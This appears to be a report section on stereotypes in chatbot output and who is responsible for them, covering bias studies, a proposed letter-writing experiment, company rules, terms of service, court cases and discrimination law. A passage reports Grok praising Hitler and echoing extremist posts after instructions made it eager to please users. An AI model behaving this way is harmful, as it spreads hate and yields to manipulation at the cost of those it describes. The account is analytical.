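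In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted this test for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026. The researchers counted the tokens in those steps instead of measuring response times. They instructed the model either to always sort men under career and women under family or to do the reverse, then gave it a single name to sort. In the paper's illustration, a model used 64 tokens to put Steve under career and 192 to put him under family.

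Lee and Lai used ten versions of the test, covering race, gender, age and other topics, with 20 wordings of the prompt. Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens in most tests when the instruction went against the usual association. For race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype, probably because its safety training made it cautious about such instructions.

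So fair output can hide unequal processing. Someone who saw only the answer "family" would not know that it took three times as many tokens. It is less clear whether the process is biased in a harmful sense. Lee and Lai also tested flowers and insects, where no social group is involved. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally reason for longer when a first guess conflicts with their later reasoning. The extra tokens may therefore show only that the instruction was unexpected.

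The content of the intermediate steps can't establish harm either. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers doubt that these steps faithfully show how a model reaches its answer. To establish harm, a study would have to link the extra processing to a worse result for someone, for example when a company limits how long its model can reason.

Reasoning can also change the answers. Apsel and Jones asked models to assign names such as Ben and Julia to words about careers and family, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means the choices have no consistent lean.

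| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is more informative than GPT's because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while for GPT they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. They found no similar reduction for words with no social content, such as "cause", which people tend to use about bad things, so reasoning evidently didn't weaken all associations. This may be because the models detected the social stereotypes and avoided them, while the underlying associations remained.

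For a user who wants a fair letter, the output matters most. But a model that avoids stereotypes only when it detects them may fail when they are subtle. Tests should therefore include subtle cases and report whether the model's reasoning was turned on.

### A test that would settle the claim

A decisive test of the weak form of the claim would vary three things independently in a request for a reference letter.

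| What varies | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the person | Name only | Name and laboratory record |
| Detail about the task | "A reference letter" | The letter's purpose, reader and format |
| Instruction | None | "Avoid gender stereotypes" |

This gives eight prompts. Each would have a version for a woman and a version for a man, identical except for the name, with several names for each gender. Neutral filler would make all eight the same length. Because people don't pad real requests, a ninth prompt would be the ordinary short request without filler, which would also help show whether the filler has an effect.

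The researchers would need several records, and outside readers would check that none hints at gender. Raters who can't see the name or pronouns would judge whether each letter emphasises achievement or likeability. An automated judge could score the rest once its scores matched the raters' for letters about both men and women. The researchers would count refusals and requests for more information as separate outcomes.

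The main result would be the change in the gap between women and men:

gap = share of women's letters that emphasise likeability − share of men's letters that do

effect of the record = average of (gap with the record − gap without it)

The average covers all four combinations of task detail and instruction. Both letters include the same record, so anything it adds equally to both cancels out, which removes the mechanical effect.

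With 40 hand-written paraphrases and 20 letters per paraphrase for each of the 16 versions of the eight main prompts, the test would need 40 × 20 × 16 = 12,800 letters per model. If wording had no effect of its own, this sample would detect a 5-point change in the gap about four times in five. Since wording does matter, the researchers should base their margin of error on the differences among paraphrases, and adding paraphrases would help more than adding letters. The scale is realistic because Basu and Chakraborty collected about 54,000 responses from each of six models.

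The test should cover current models from several companies, with reasoning on and off where users can choose, and through both consumer apps and programming interfaces. The researchers should commit to their criteria in advance. The weak form would pass if adding the record or the task detail, without a fairness instruction, narrowed the gap in most models and adding filler did not. It would fail if the gap stayed the same or widened. If only the instruction narrowed the gap, users should be advised to ask for fairness rather than add detail. A second round should use stories and images, since a result for letters might not hold for either.

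## Moral arguments about users and developers

Such a test could show that detail reduces stereotypes, but not who is responsible for them. That question is difficult partly because "responsible" can mean either deserving blame for what happened or having a duty to prevent it next time. A professor who signs a letter about Kelly has a duty to read it first, even if its stereotypes came entirely from the chatbot's defaults.

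### Six grounds and four cases

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm on some mix of six grounds: whether they helped cause it, whether they could have changed what happened, what they knew or could reasonably have found out, what they intended, whether they benefited, and how much effort it would have taken to avoid the harm. Benefit matters because it seems unfair for someone to keep the gains from an activity and leave the harms to others.

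The table applies five of these grounds to four cases in which a professor asks a chatbot about Kelly. Benefit is the same in all four because the professor saves time and the developer gains or keeps a customer.

| Ground | Bare request, stereotyped letter | Full record, stereotyped letter | Loaded prompt | Letter sent unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Professor leaves a gap and the model fills it | Model adds the stereotype despite the record | Professor supplies the assumption and the model develops it | Professor delivers the text to its reader |
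| Control | Shared | Mostly the developer's | Shared | The professor's |
| Knowledge | Developer can measure the default, professor sees one letter | Same as for the bare request | Professor can see the assumption but may not recognise it as one | Professor could have learned the wording by reading |
| Intent | None | None | Sometimes the professor's | Usually none |
| Easiest prevention | A better default, or a question about Kelly's record | Better training, or editing | Leaving out the assumption, or a model that challenges it | One careful reading |

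Helping to cause a stereotyped letter is, by itself, a weak reason to blame a user. The professor's short prompt contributed to the letter, but so did Kelly's decision to apply for a doctorate. Blaming users is hardest to defend in the full-record case, where the professor followed the usual advice and still got a stereotyped letter.

Intent matters most when the prompt is loaded. A professor who writes such a prompt may want material to use against Kelly, or may be repeating a colleague's complaint without noticing what it assumes. Professors have a duty to read the letter before sending it, however they worded the prompt, but reading Kelly's letter won't show them how a letter for Joseph would have differed.

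### The case for user responsibility

Users start the exchange, can ask for changes and decide what to do with the result. They also know things that no developer can know. For example, only the professor can tell whether warmth is Kelly's most important quality, or whether the letter has left out her best experiment.

Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) argue in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* that who should be responsible for dealing with a fairness risk depends on how much control users have over the output and whether the model's decisions directly affect them. For example, if a facial recognition system wrongly matches someone to surveillance footage, that person has no control over the system, so its owners must take responsibility for the risk.

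Their contrasting example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Users can steer it with their prompts and the images don't directly harm them, so in the paper's view OpenAI "did not have to own this risk" and could have published disclaimers and instructions for getting more varied images, then let users decide what they wanted. Parraga and colleagues still hold the creators of data and models responsible for communicating fairness risks.

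Both parts of the argument have problems. Parraga and colleagues point out that DALL-E can produce varied images with the right prompts, but ordinary users may not find those prompts. Bianchi and colleagues found that even specific prompts don't always work with Stable Diffusion.

The argument about harm leaves out the people the output describes. Kelly didn't write the prompt and can't revise it, yet she could lose a place because of the letter. Her position is much closer to that of the person in the surveillance footage than to the DALL-E user's. If the letter doesn't harm the professor, the professor also has less to lose from a mistake, which is a reason to expect less care.

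*Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) gives a broader account of what users contribute. It is about misinformation, but its three categories of user behaviour also apply to stereotypes. Intent concerns whether people spread falsehoods deliberately or unknowingly. Accountability concerns what people owe when they delegate a task to AI. Influence concerns how users affect the models, for example through feedback that developers use in training. If people rate letters higher when they match their expectations of women, they could help strengthen the default that the next user encounters.

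Benhammou draws on Loi and Spielkamp's work on how delegating to AI can weaken accountability. So many people may be involved that nobody can identify who was responsible. An organisation may push someone to use a system that conflicts with that person's goals. Or someone may accept a system's output without understanding how the system works. Benhammou considers only this last problem to be within individual users' control.

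### What users can't see

Ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have known better. It is reasonable to expect regular users to know that chatbots can stereotype, but much less reasonable to expect them to know which stereotype a particular model currently tends toward, since these tendencies differ even between models from the same company and can change with an update. Users may therefore have a general duty to be cautious, but hardly a duty to know each model's tendencies.

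Benhammou's survey suggests that caution about facts from chatbots is common, at least among a well-educated group. Benhammou collected 35 usable responses through LinkedIn and WhatsApp. All but one respondent knew that chatbots invent facts, and 77 percent said they had never passed on AI-generated content without thoroughly checking it. When Benhammou asked how the community could help address problems with AI, few mentioned their own behaviour. Such a small and unusual sample is weak evidence about users in general.

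Fact-checking doesn't work well against stereotypes, since every claim in a stereotyped letter may be true. Benhammou also asks whether it is fair to hold users accountable for every prompt when they can't verify their own influence, and leaves the question open.

Some evidence suggests that people miss subtle problems even when they are looking for them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios, and on average recognised the manipulation in about 7.5 of them. Nearly everyone noticed when a chatbot promoted particular products, but only about half objected to a needlessly long answer. Spotting manipulation is harder in everyday use, where people have no neutral reply for comparison. Stereotypes may be easier or harder to spot than manipulation, but a slightly warm adjective is at least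 as subtle as a long answer.

The experiments with dialect and habits of speech suggest that the burden of wording prompts carefully also falls unevenly. A rule that blames people for poor prompts would be hardest on those who have the least practice with chatbots or who would have to change their usual wording the most.

### The case for developer responsibility

Developers choose the training data, decide which responses to reward and determine whether a chatbot guesses or asks for clarification when a request is vague. They can foresee short prompts because they see so many of them. They can also run the same request thousands of times under different names to measure a tendency that a single response would not reveal.

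Developers can also often prevent the harm with less total effort than users. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot for a reference letter, and each could avoid a stereotyped result by spending two extra minutes on writing and checking. Because nobody can tell in advance whose letter would be affected, everyone has to spend the two minutes, which adds up to about 33,000 hours a year. Ten employees working on the problem full time would spend fewer than 20,000 hours a year, and a successful fix would also protect people whose professors didn't know to take these precautions.

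These numbers are invented, and the professor's two minutes would improve the letter in other ways. Developers also cannot be sure that a fix will work, but the drop in harm scores after reinforcement learning in OpenAI's name-swapping study is good evidence that they can greatly reduce at least one kind of stereotyping.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) argue in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that the best remedy for a harmful generated image of an identifiable person depends on the prompt. If the prompt "person" produced a defamatory picture of someone well known, the user would have done nothing wrong, so the best remedies would come earlier in development, such as filtering the training data more carefully. If a user deliberately requests a harmful picture, the user shares the responsibility, and filtering prompts may help.

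A bare request and a detailed one are both benign under this distinction, so a stereotype in either reply is mainly the developer's problem. A prompt written to get material against Kelly is harmful. The distinction works less well for a professor who sincerely asks why Kelly was too emotional to lead. Bariach and colleagues associate harmful prompts with intent, which would make the professor's question benign, but its wording still invites the stereotype. A filter can't distinguish the sincere professor from a malicious one, but a reply that challenges the assumption would suit both.

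Bariach and colleagues also distinguish harms that occur when a model generates an image from harms that occur when someone distributes it. A misleading picture of a politician may do no harm while it stays on its maker's computer. But representational harm can occur as soon as the user sees the output, and only those who build or deploy the system can prevent it at that stage.

A stereotyped bedtime story does harm when a parent reads it to a child. Kelly loses her place only if someone sends the letter, so the professor has a chance to prevent the harm by checking it first. A professor who sends the letter unread misses that chance, but this doesn't excuse the developer for the wording.

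### Defaults are never neutral

A developer who accepts this responsibility still has to decide what should replace the stereotype. Any standard, whether an equal split or the actual makeup of the workforce, would seem biased to some users. Parraga and colleagues object that when OpenAI took on the fairness risk for DALL-E, it also centralised every decision about what counts as unfair.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that the ethical task is to distinguish biases that perpetuate injustice from those that make creativity, style and cultural specificity possible, rather than to eliminate all bias. For example, a story set in a Norwegian village should probably have mostly Norwegian names. A developer who treated every such pattern as a fault would make stories less stereotyped but also less specific to their setting.

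The objection that every default favours something is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers can simply remove bias. It doesn't relieve developers of responsibility, because if so, whoever sets the default has made a choice and should be able to give reasons for it. The objection applies much more to who appears in a story than to how a model describes two people with the same record.

Silent corrections raise a separate problem because companies change what people get without asking them, as with DALL·E 2's apparent additions to prompts and Gemini's German soldiers. A developer can avoid some of this by making its assumptions visible. For example, the chatbot could mention that it made the pilot a woman and offer to change this. Klenk suggests that systems could disclose the assumptions and value judgements behind their output, which might help clarify who is responsible.

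Having a chatbot disclose its assumptions has drawbacks. Few parents want a bedtime story with notes on the hero's gender, age and hair colour. Disclosure also works better for choices that are easy to name. A chatbot can report that it made a pilot female, but it is much harder to get a chatbot to report that it called a candidate "warm" partly because the candidate's name was Kelly.

### What developers' own documents say

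AI companies have published rules for how their models should handle gaps in a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave. It distinguishes instructed output, which someone explicitly requests, from uninstructed output, which depends on Claude's judgement, and states that "Uninstructed behaviors are generally held to a higher standard than instructed behaviors." Askell and colleagues consider a financial adviser who spontaneously puts a client's money into bad investments more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions, though both may have acted wrongly.

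Askell and colleagues don't apply this distinction to stereotypes, but it has a fairly clear implication for them. The professor asked for a letter and didn't ask for it to dwell on Kelly's warmth, so a stereotype that Claude adds to a bare request is a worse failure than one the user asks for. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the strong form of the claim, which blames the user for saying too little. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a request for a letter is also a request for some description of the person.

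A user's instruction doesn't justify every output. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes even if a user requests them. They also compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. In this comparison, the professor is the client, and Kelly is one of the people the codes protect, since she has to live with the result.

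Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. But it also lists unnecessary questions among the habits that make Claude annoying, at least in simple tasks Claude carries out on the user's behalf. A request for a letter about someone Claude knows nothing about seems ambiguous enough to justify a question, while a request for a bedtime story probably isn't.

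OpenAI (2025) similarly acknowledges in its *Model Spec* that its defaults won't work for all users and contexts. Its example is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. Deleting files is a far more obvious mistake than choosing a slightly stereotyped adjective, so a model could follow this rule well and still write the same letter about Kelly.

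According to OpenAI's summary, most of the *Model Spec* consists of guidelines that users and developers can override. Fairness seems harder to override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Uphold fairness" separately from the user-level rules and the guidelines. The instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions is one of the guidelines. In that version, a user could therefore tell ChatGPT not to ask clarifying questions, but presumably could not override the fairness instruction.

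These documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to its constitution. The rules for handling requests also don't settle what a company owes someone like Kelly when its model falls short. But a company that publishes instructions for handling vague requests can't plausibly claim that it didn't expect any.

### Sharing the responsibility

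In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that developers, institutions, users and societies share responsibility for what a chatbot produces, each according to how they influence the result. They add that this doesn't dilute anyone's responsibility or mean that everyone has an equal share. The last column of the table applies their account to Kelly's letter.

| Party | What Germani and Spitale expect | What this could mean for Kelly's letter |
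|---|---|---|
| Developers | Systems that are robust, honest about their limits and hard to manipulate | Test letters under different names and disclose any gap |
| Institutions | Policies, training and accountability structures | The university tells staff how to check generated letters |
| Users | Open framing, relevant evidence and verification | The professor supplies her record and edits the result |
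| Societies | Laws and norms about acceptable use | People decide whether generated references are acceptable at all |

Their advice to users partly supports the case for detailed prompts. They recommend "knowledge injection", in which the user supplies knowledge for the model to organise, or has it retrieve sources, rather than treating the model as an authority. Giving a chatbot Kelly's record is an example. But they also warn that background information is useful only if it changes the output, and that no prompt can fully compensate for biased training data. They reject the idea of the skilled prompter as a wizard, partly because it encourages people to work on their prompts instead of learning to judge the answers.

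Germani and Spitale illustrate shared responsibility with a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical or policy measure works, requests supporting references and presents the result as an objective summary. The user is at fault for the deceptive framing and for not checking the result. The model's design contributes if the model complies with the request, invents references or hides uncertainty. An institution is also responsible if it uses such text in important decisions without verifying it.

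This example combines a loaded prompt with unchecked publication, so it is easy to find fault with everyone involved. It is less useful for judging a case in which a professor sends a short, innocent request and gets a subtly stereotyped letter. The developer should have built a robust system and the professor should verify the output, but the account leaves open how much checking is enough and whether the professor has to do more if the developer has done too little.

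Germani and Spitale argue that when users lack the knowledge to judge an answer, more of the burden shifts to sources, verification mechanisms and system designs that make the answer easier to inspect. Their argument is about factual claims, but the same reasoning works for stereotypes. The professor can see whether the letter mentions Kelly's experiments and should correct it if it doesn't, while the developer can see how letters differ across thousands of names and should correct that difference. A duty based on what each party can observe is easier to apply than a general appeal to share responsibility.

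Klenk warns that generative AI can obscure responsibility as well as redistribute it. A chatbot that converses like a colleague encourages people to defer to its judgement, even if they know it doesn't understand the subject. Klenk also discusses the argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI risk blame for bad results but don't earn corresponding credit for good ones. People will blame a professor who signs an unfair letter written with AI, but the professor deserves less praise for an excellent one than for writing it alone. This gives professors a good reason to read what they sign. It also makes them easy to blame, because they are far more visible than whoever trained the model.

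### Whom people blame

Shi and colleagues asked their 34 participants who was responsible for the manipulative replies. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. When it produced dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. In a scenario about excessive flattery, six blamed the user, one of them because the user had trusted the chatbot blindly.

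Participants who noticed a manipulation and considered it deceptive often blamed deliberate design choices. Those who missed it or thought it was normal more often blamed the model or the user. If people judge stereotypes in the same way, developers may escape blame for the subtlest ones, which users are least able to correct. The public would then not reliably blame those who could have prevented the harm.

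One participant in Shi and colleagues' study thought that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". This is a problem for Parraga and colleagues' proposal that OpenAI should rely on disclaimers and prompting advice, because a disclaimer could shift blame to users without changing the images. Shi and colleagues conclude that human organisations should be accountable and that "the AI did it" is no defence, although they also expect users to be careful. Their participants were mostly young and judged manipulation, so the numbers may not reflect how the wider public would assign blame for a stereotyped letter.

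### If short prompts reveal defaults

Suppose researchers establish that adding a person's record to a short prompt reduces stereotypes. Someone who favours user responsibility could conclude that users now have an easy remedy and no excuse for ignoring it. Someone who favours developer responsibility could reply that the model still produces stereotypes unless someone prevents it. Both can accept the result because it gives users and developers more control, by showing them what to add to a prompt or fix in the model.

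However, the word "reveal" suggests that responsibility lies more with the developer. If a car pulls to the left whenever the driver loosens their grip, the loose grip reveals a fault that was already in the steering. The driver should still hold the wheel, especially after learning about the fault, and the manufacturer should still repair it. Similarly, evidence that short prompts bring out stereotypes can give users a new duty without relieving developers of theirs.

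How much of a duty it gives them depends on several further facts.

| If the evidence shows that... | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detail reliably prevents the stereotype and users know it | Should add detail when the stakes are high | Should still improve the default |
| Detail helps but users don't know when they need it | Have little to answer for | Should have the chatbot ask for the missing facts |
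| The stereotype persists despite the detail | Can only edit or discard the result | Have nearly all the responsibility for the wording |
| Added detail introduces new group differences | Are not at fault for following advice to add it | Should test realistic prompts as well as short ones |
| Loaded wording causes most of the stereotypes | Have more to answer for, especially if they intended it | Should train the model to challenge the assumption |

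The letters that Wan and colleagues based on full biographies currently belong at least partly in the third row, and the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks belong in the fourth. For most tasks, the evidence is too mixed to justify blaming users just for writing short prompts.

The stakes also affect what we can reasonably expect of users. A parent who asks for a bedtime story can fairly leave the details to the chatbot, and if boys in the stories keep going on adventures while girls stay home, the developer is in the best position to notice. A professor who uses a chatbot to write a reference should give it the student's record and read the letter carefully, because the student's application depends on the letter and she may never see it.

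## How contracts, courts and companies assign responsibility

Before people can use a chatbot, they have to accept its terms of service, a contract that covers who is responsible for the output. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six services as they applied to consumers in the EU: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. They used 59 questions to analyse 21 documents, in the versions online on 6 November 2025.

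All six services made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the company's rules, and a user whose output broke those rules could lose their account. Users were also liable for their inputs and outputs, particularly if a third party complained, while none of the companies accepted liability for outputs. Yet none of the terms explained how an input leads to a particular output or linked to guidance on controlling the output.

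Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't fulfil this responsibility, because the company determines how the model works and adds a system prompt to whatever users type. If an output breaks a rule, users can only change the input "and hope for the best". Every company except Google also explicitly prohibited jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and reverse engineering. A professor who compares Kelly's letter with one for Joseph can't examine the model to find out why they differ.

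The study covered only documents that form part of the contract. Companies also publish advice and rules for their models elsewhere, such as in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. They can change those pages without telling users, and users may struggle to rely on them in a dispute.

Courts might not enforce some of these terms. Under EU law, a term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues consider several of the terms potentially unfair, including those that let a company change the service without notice. The only term they describe as clearly unfair is DeepSeek's rule that Chinese law applies wherever the user lives. No court has ruled on their assessments.

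*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms of 1 January 2026 as stating that users "own the Output" but "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Under Anthropic's consumer terms, people use its services solely at their own risk, and the company caps its total liability, at $100 for anyone who has paid less than that. OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over outputs, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

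A professor who sees only Kelly's letter can check its accuracy much more easily than its "appropriateness". OpenAI's earlier terms, from December 2024, went further and prohibited using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as education or employment decisions. That rule arguably covers a reference letter, however well the professor words the prompt.

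These contracts bind only the company and the user. Kelly never agreed to them, so they can't take away any claim she has against either. At most, they can determine which of the two ultimately pays.

### Song lyrics from a simple prompt

The Munich Regional Court I had to decide whether OpenAI or the user was responsible for ChatGPT's output in GEMA v OpenAI, a copyright case decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs, either exactly or with slight changes. A prompt as simple as "reproduce the chorus of the song 'Atemlos'" was enough, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

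According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that users create the output by writing the prompt and are therefore responsible for it. The court rejected this argument because OpenAI had chosen the training data, was responsible for the model's architecture and operated the service, and because its models had generated the specific content. The court accepted that control could pass to a user who "provoked" an output, but held that GEMA's simple prompts had not done so. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages.

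On 31 July 2026, the same court reached a similar conclusion about Suno, whose model generates music. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes prompts that gave a song's title, lyrics and musical style. GEMA ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs most like the originals. Suno called the prompts complex and deliberately aimed at infringement, and argued that GEMA, as the user, was solely responsible. The court called the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the infringing outputs to "systemic causes" such as the training data and the model's architecture.

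Suno also tried to use the legal protection for hosting services, which store other people's content. The court rejected this defence because Suno had played an active part in generating the music. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in a ruling quoted in London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output*. It held that a provider whose algorithm determines how and in what order information appears has control over that information, and so can't claim the protection.

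Neither Munich judgment is final. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists *GEMA v. OpenAI* as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Suno judgment could still be appealed when Simmons & Simmons wrote about it in August 2026.

A case before the Court of Justice of the European Union may clarify when chatbot providers are responsible. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google because Gemini retrieved its articles and used them in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed that a provider should be responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. According to the court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his advice isn't binding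 and the judges are only beginning their deliberations.

The second situation would make a company's precautions legally important. If a similar rule applied to stereotypes, a developer that tested its chatbot under different names and corrected the disparities it found would be in a better legal position than one that did not test.

### From lyrics to stereotypes

The Munich court's reasoning about control applies fairly well to a stereotyped letter, since OpenAI also chose the training data and designed the model that describes Kelly as warm. The professor's case is stronger than GEMA's in one respect, because the professor never asked for warmth, whereas GEMA asked for a particular song by name and got it. The professor has hardly taken control of the output by requesting a reference letter if requesting a song's chorus isn't enough to do so.

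In these judgments, however, the court used "simple" to distinguish ordinary requests from attempts to manipulate the model, so a simple prompt can still be specific. The request for the chorus of "Atemlos" is short but leaves almost nothing open, and the Suno prompts could include a song's entire lyrics. A detailed prompt with Kelly's full record could therefore be just as "simple" as a request for "a reference letter for Kelly".

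Loaded prompts resemble the prompts covered by the exception for provoked outputs. A user who spends five messages defending a stereotype before the chatbot agrees has done much more to produce the answer than GEMA did. But the court didn't have to decide exactly where provocation begins, because it found GEMA's prompts simple. A sincere question about why Kelly was too emotional to lead might or might not count as provocation.

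Proving the harm would also be harder. A long, nearly exact copy of a song's lyrics is strong evidence that the model memorised them, because a coincidence is so unlikely, whereas a single warm letter about Kelly proves almost nothing. GEMA could legitimately select the most similar outputs from up to 176 attempts, since each recognisable copy can infringe copyright. Selecting the most stereotyped of 176 letters would be misleading, because stereotyping has to be measured by averaging across many letters.

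The greatest obstacle is that copyright owners have a specific right to control copying, while nobody has an equivalent right not to be described with a stereotype. The court dismissed only one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated general personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong authors. Personality rights are closer to Kelly's interests than copyright is, but a false attribution of lyrics is too different from a stereotyped reference for the dismissal to predict whether a claim by her would succeed.

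*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) similarly warns that AI's consequences are so far-reaching that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of them. The Munich cases therefore help judge the argument that users create the output, but they don't make stereotypes unlawful.

### Grok and the company's own instructions

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain its chatbot's prejudice in public. On 8 July, Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with hatred of white people. It named Hitler when a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with an account that had apparently celebrated children's deaths in the Texas floods.

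Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please and be manipulated. On 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a more detailed explanation that put more of the blame on itself. For 16 hours, an update had told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts. The company removed the instructions.

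The two explanations are compatible. Some users supplied hateful material or leading questions, and xAI's instructions made Grok more likely to go along with them. Even under Musk's explanation, users aren't wholly to blame, because developers can make a chatbot less eager to please. Users also could not have known about the update when they wrote their posts.

xAI also stated that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. That was a convenient explanation for a company that released a new model, Grok 4, the same week. It may be correct about what triggered the posts, but it doesn't explain why a few sentences of instructions were enough to make the model praise Hitler.

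Users contributed even less to an incident two months earlier. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. A user who had asked about baseball could not have prevented such an answer by making the question more detailed.

The company emphasised users' responsibility much more strongly when people used Grok to make sexual images. Pandit and colleagues report that when Grok produced sexual abuse material involving children, X, which xAI owned by then, repeated that only users were responsible for the output. In January 2026, however, X restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, which shows that the company had some control over the output.

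Both theories of responsibility have since reached the courts. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over sexual images, and late in the year US states sued the company over such images. xAI blames the person who used the generator, while the states blame the company that built and operated it. A court could accept both theories, holding a user liable for requesting an illegal image and the company liable for making it so easy to produce. The cases don't concern stereotypes, and a user who deliberately requests a sexual image of a real person is in a very different position from a professor who requests a letter.

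### What discrimination law asks

Discrimination law applies to how people are treated in particular areas, such as employment, education, housing and services. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that seems neutral disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

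In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provision, so job applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

These laws apply to an employer even when a chatbot made the recommendation. The wording of the prompt matters mainly as evidence of intent. An instruction to reject women would help prove intent to discriminate, and an instruction not to discriminate might help an employer argue that it had no such intent. Neither would determine whether the screening tool had an unlawful effect. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in hiring decisions even when the prompt prohibited discrimination, so relying on the wording alone would be legally risky for an employer.

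Most of those gaps favoured Black and female candidates, but that doesn't make them lawful. In Ames v Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the US Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. A white man who lost an interview because a model treated his name differently could bring a claim too.

Responsibility usually starts with the employer because it makes the hiring decision, but a software company may share that responsibility. In Mobley v Workday, an applicant rejected for more than a hundred jobs sued Workday, whose software employers used to screen applications. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be sued as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether Workday had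 discriminated.

Kelly would have a harder case than a rejected job applicant if a doctoral programme turned her down after reading a letter that emphasised her kindness. US law prohibits sex discrimination in admissions to most graduate programmes that receive federal money, but the admissions committee may have treated all the letters alike, since the difference arose when the professor used the chatbot. Kelly would need to show that her sex affected the letter and that the letter affected the decision, and she may have waived her right to read the letter.

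### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to what an AI system is for and who controls it. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but personal, non-professional use does not count, so a parent who generates a bedtime story is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act's definition of "deployer" is broader than the one used elsewhere in this report, since a company can be a deployer under the Act by using a finished product.

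The strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those the Act calls high-risk. These include systems intended to screen job applications, evaluate candidates or determine admission to educational institutions. Providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. They must also supply instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it.

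Deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This last duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring better prompts. It covers only organisations that use high-risk systems and the inputs they control, so it can't make an applicant responsible for how a model responds to their dialect.

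An organisation can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original developer still has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but these mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, systemic risks.

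Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties for hiring and admissions were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Discrimination law covers hiring and admissions decisions regardless of the timetable.

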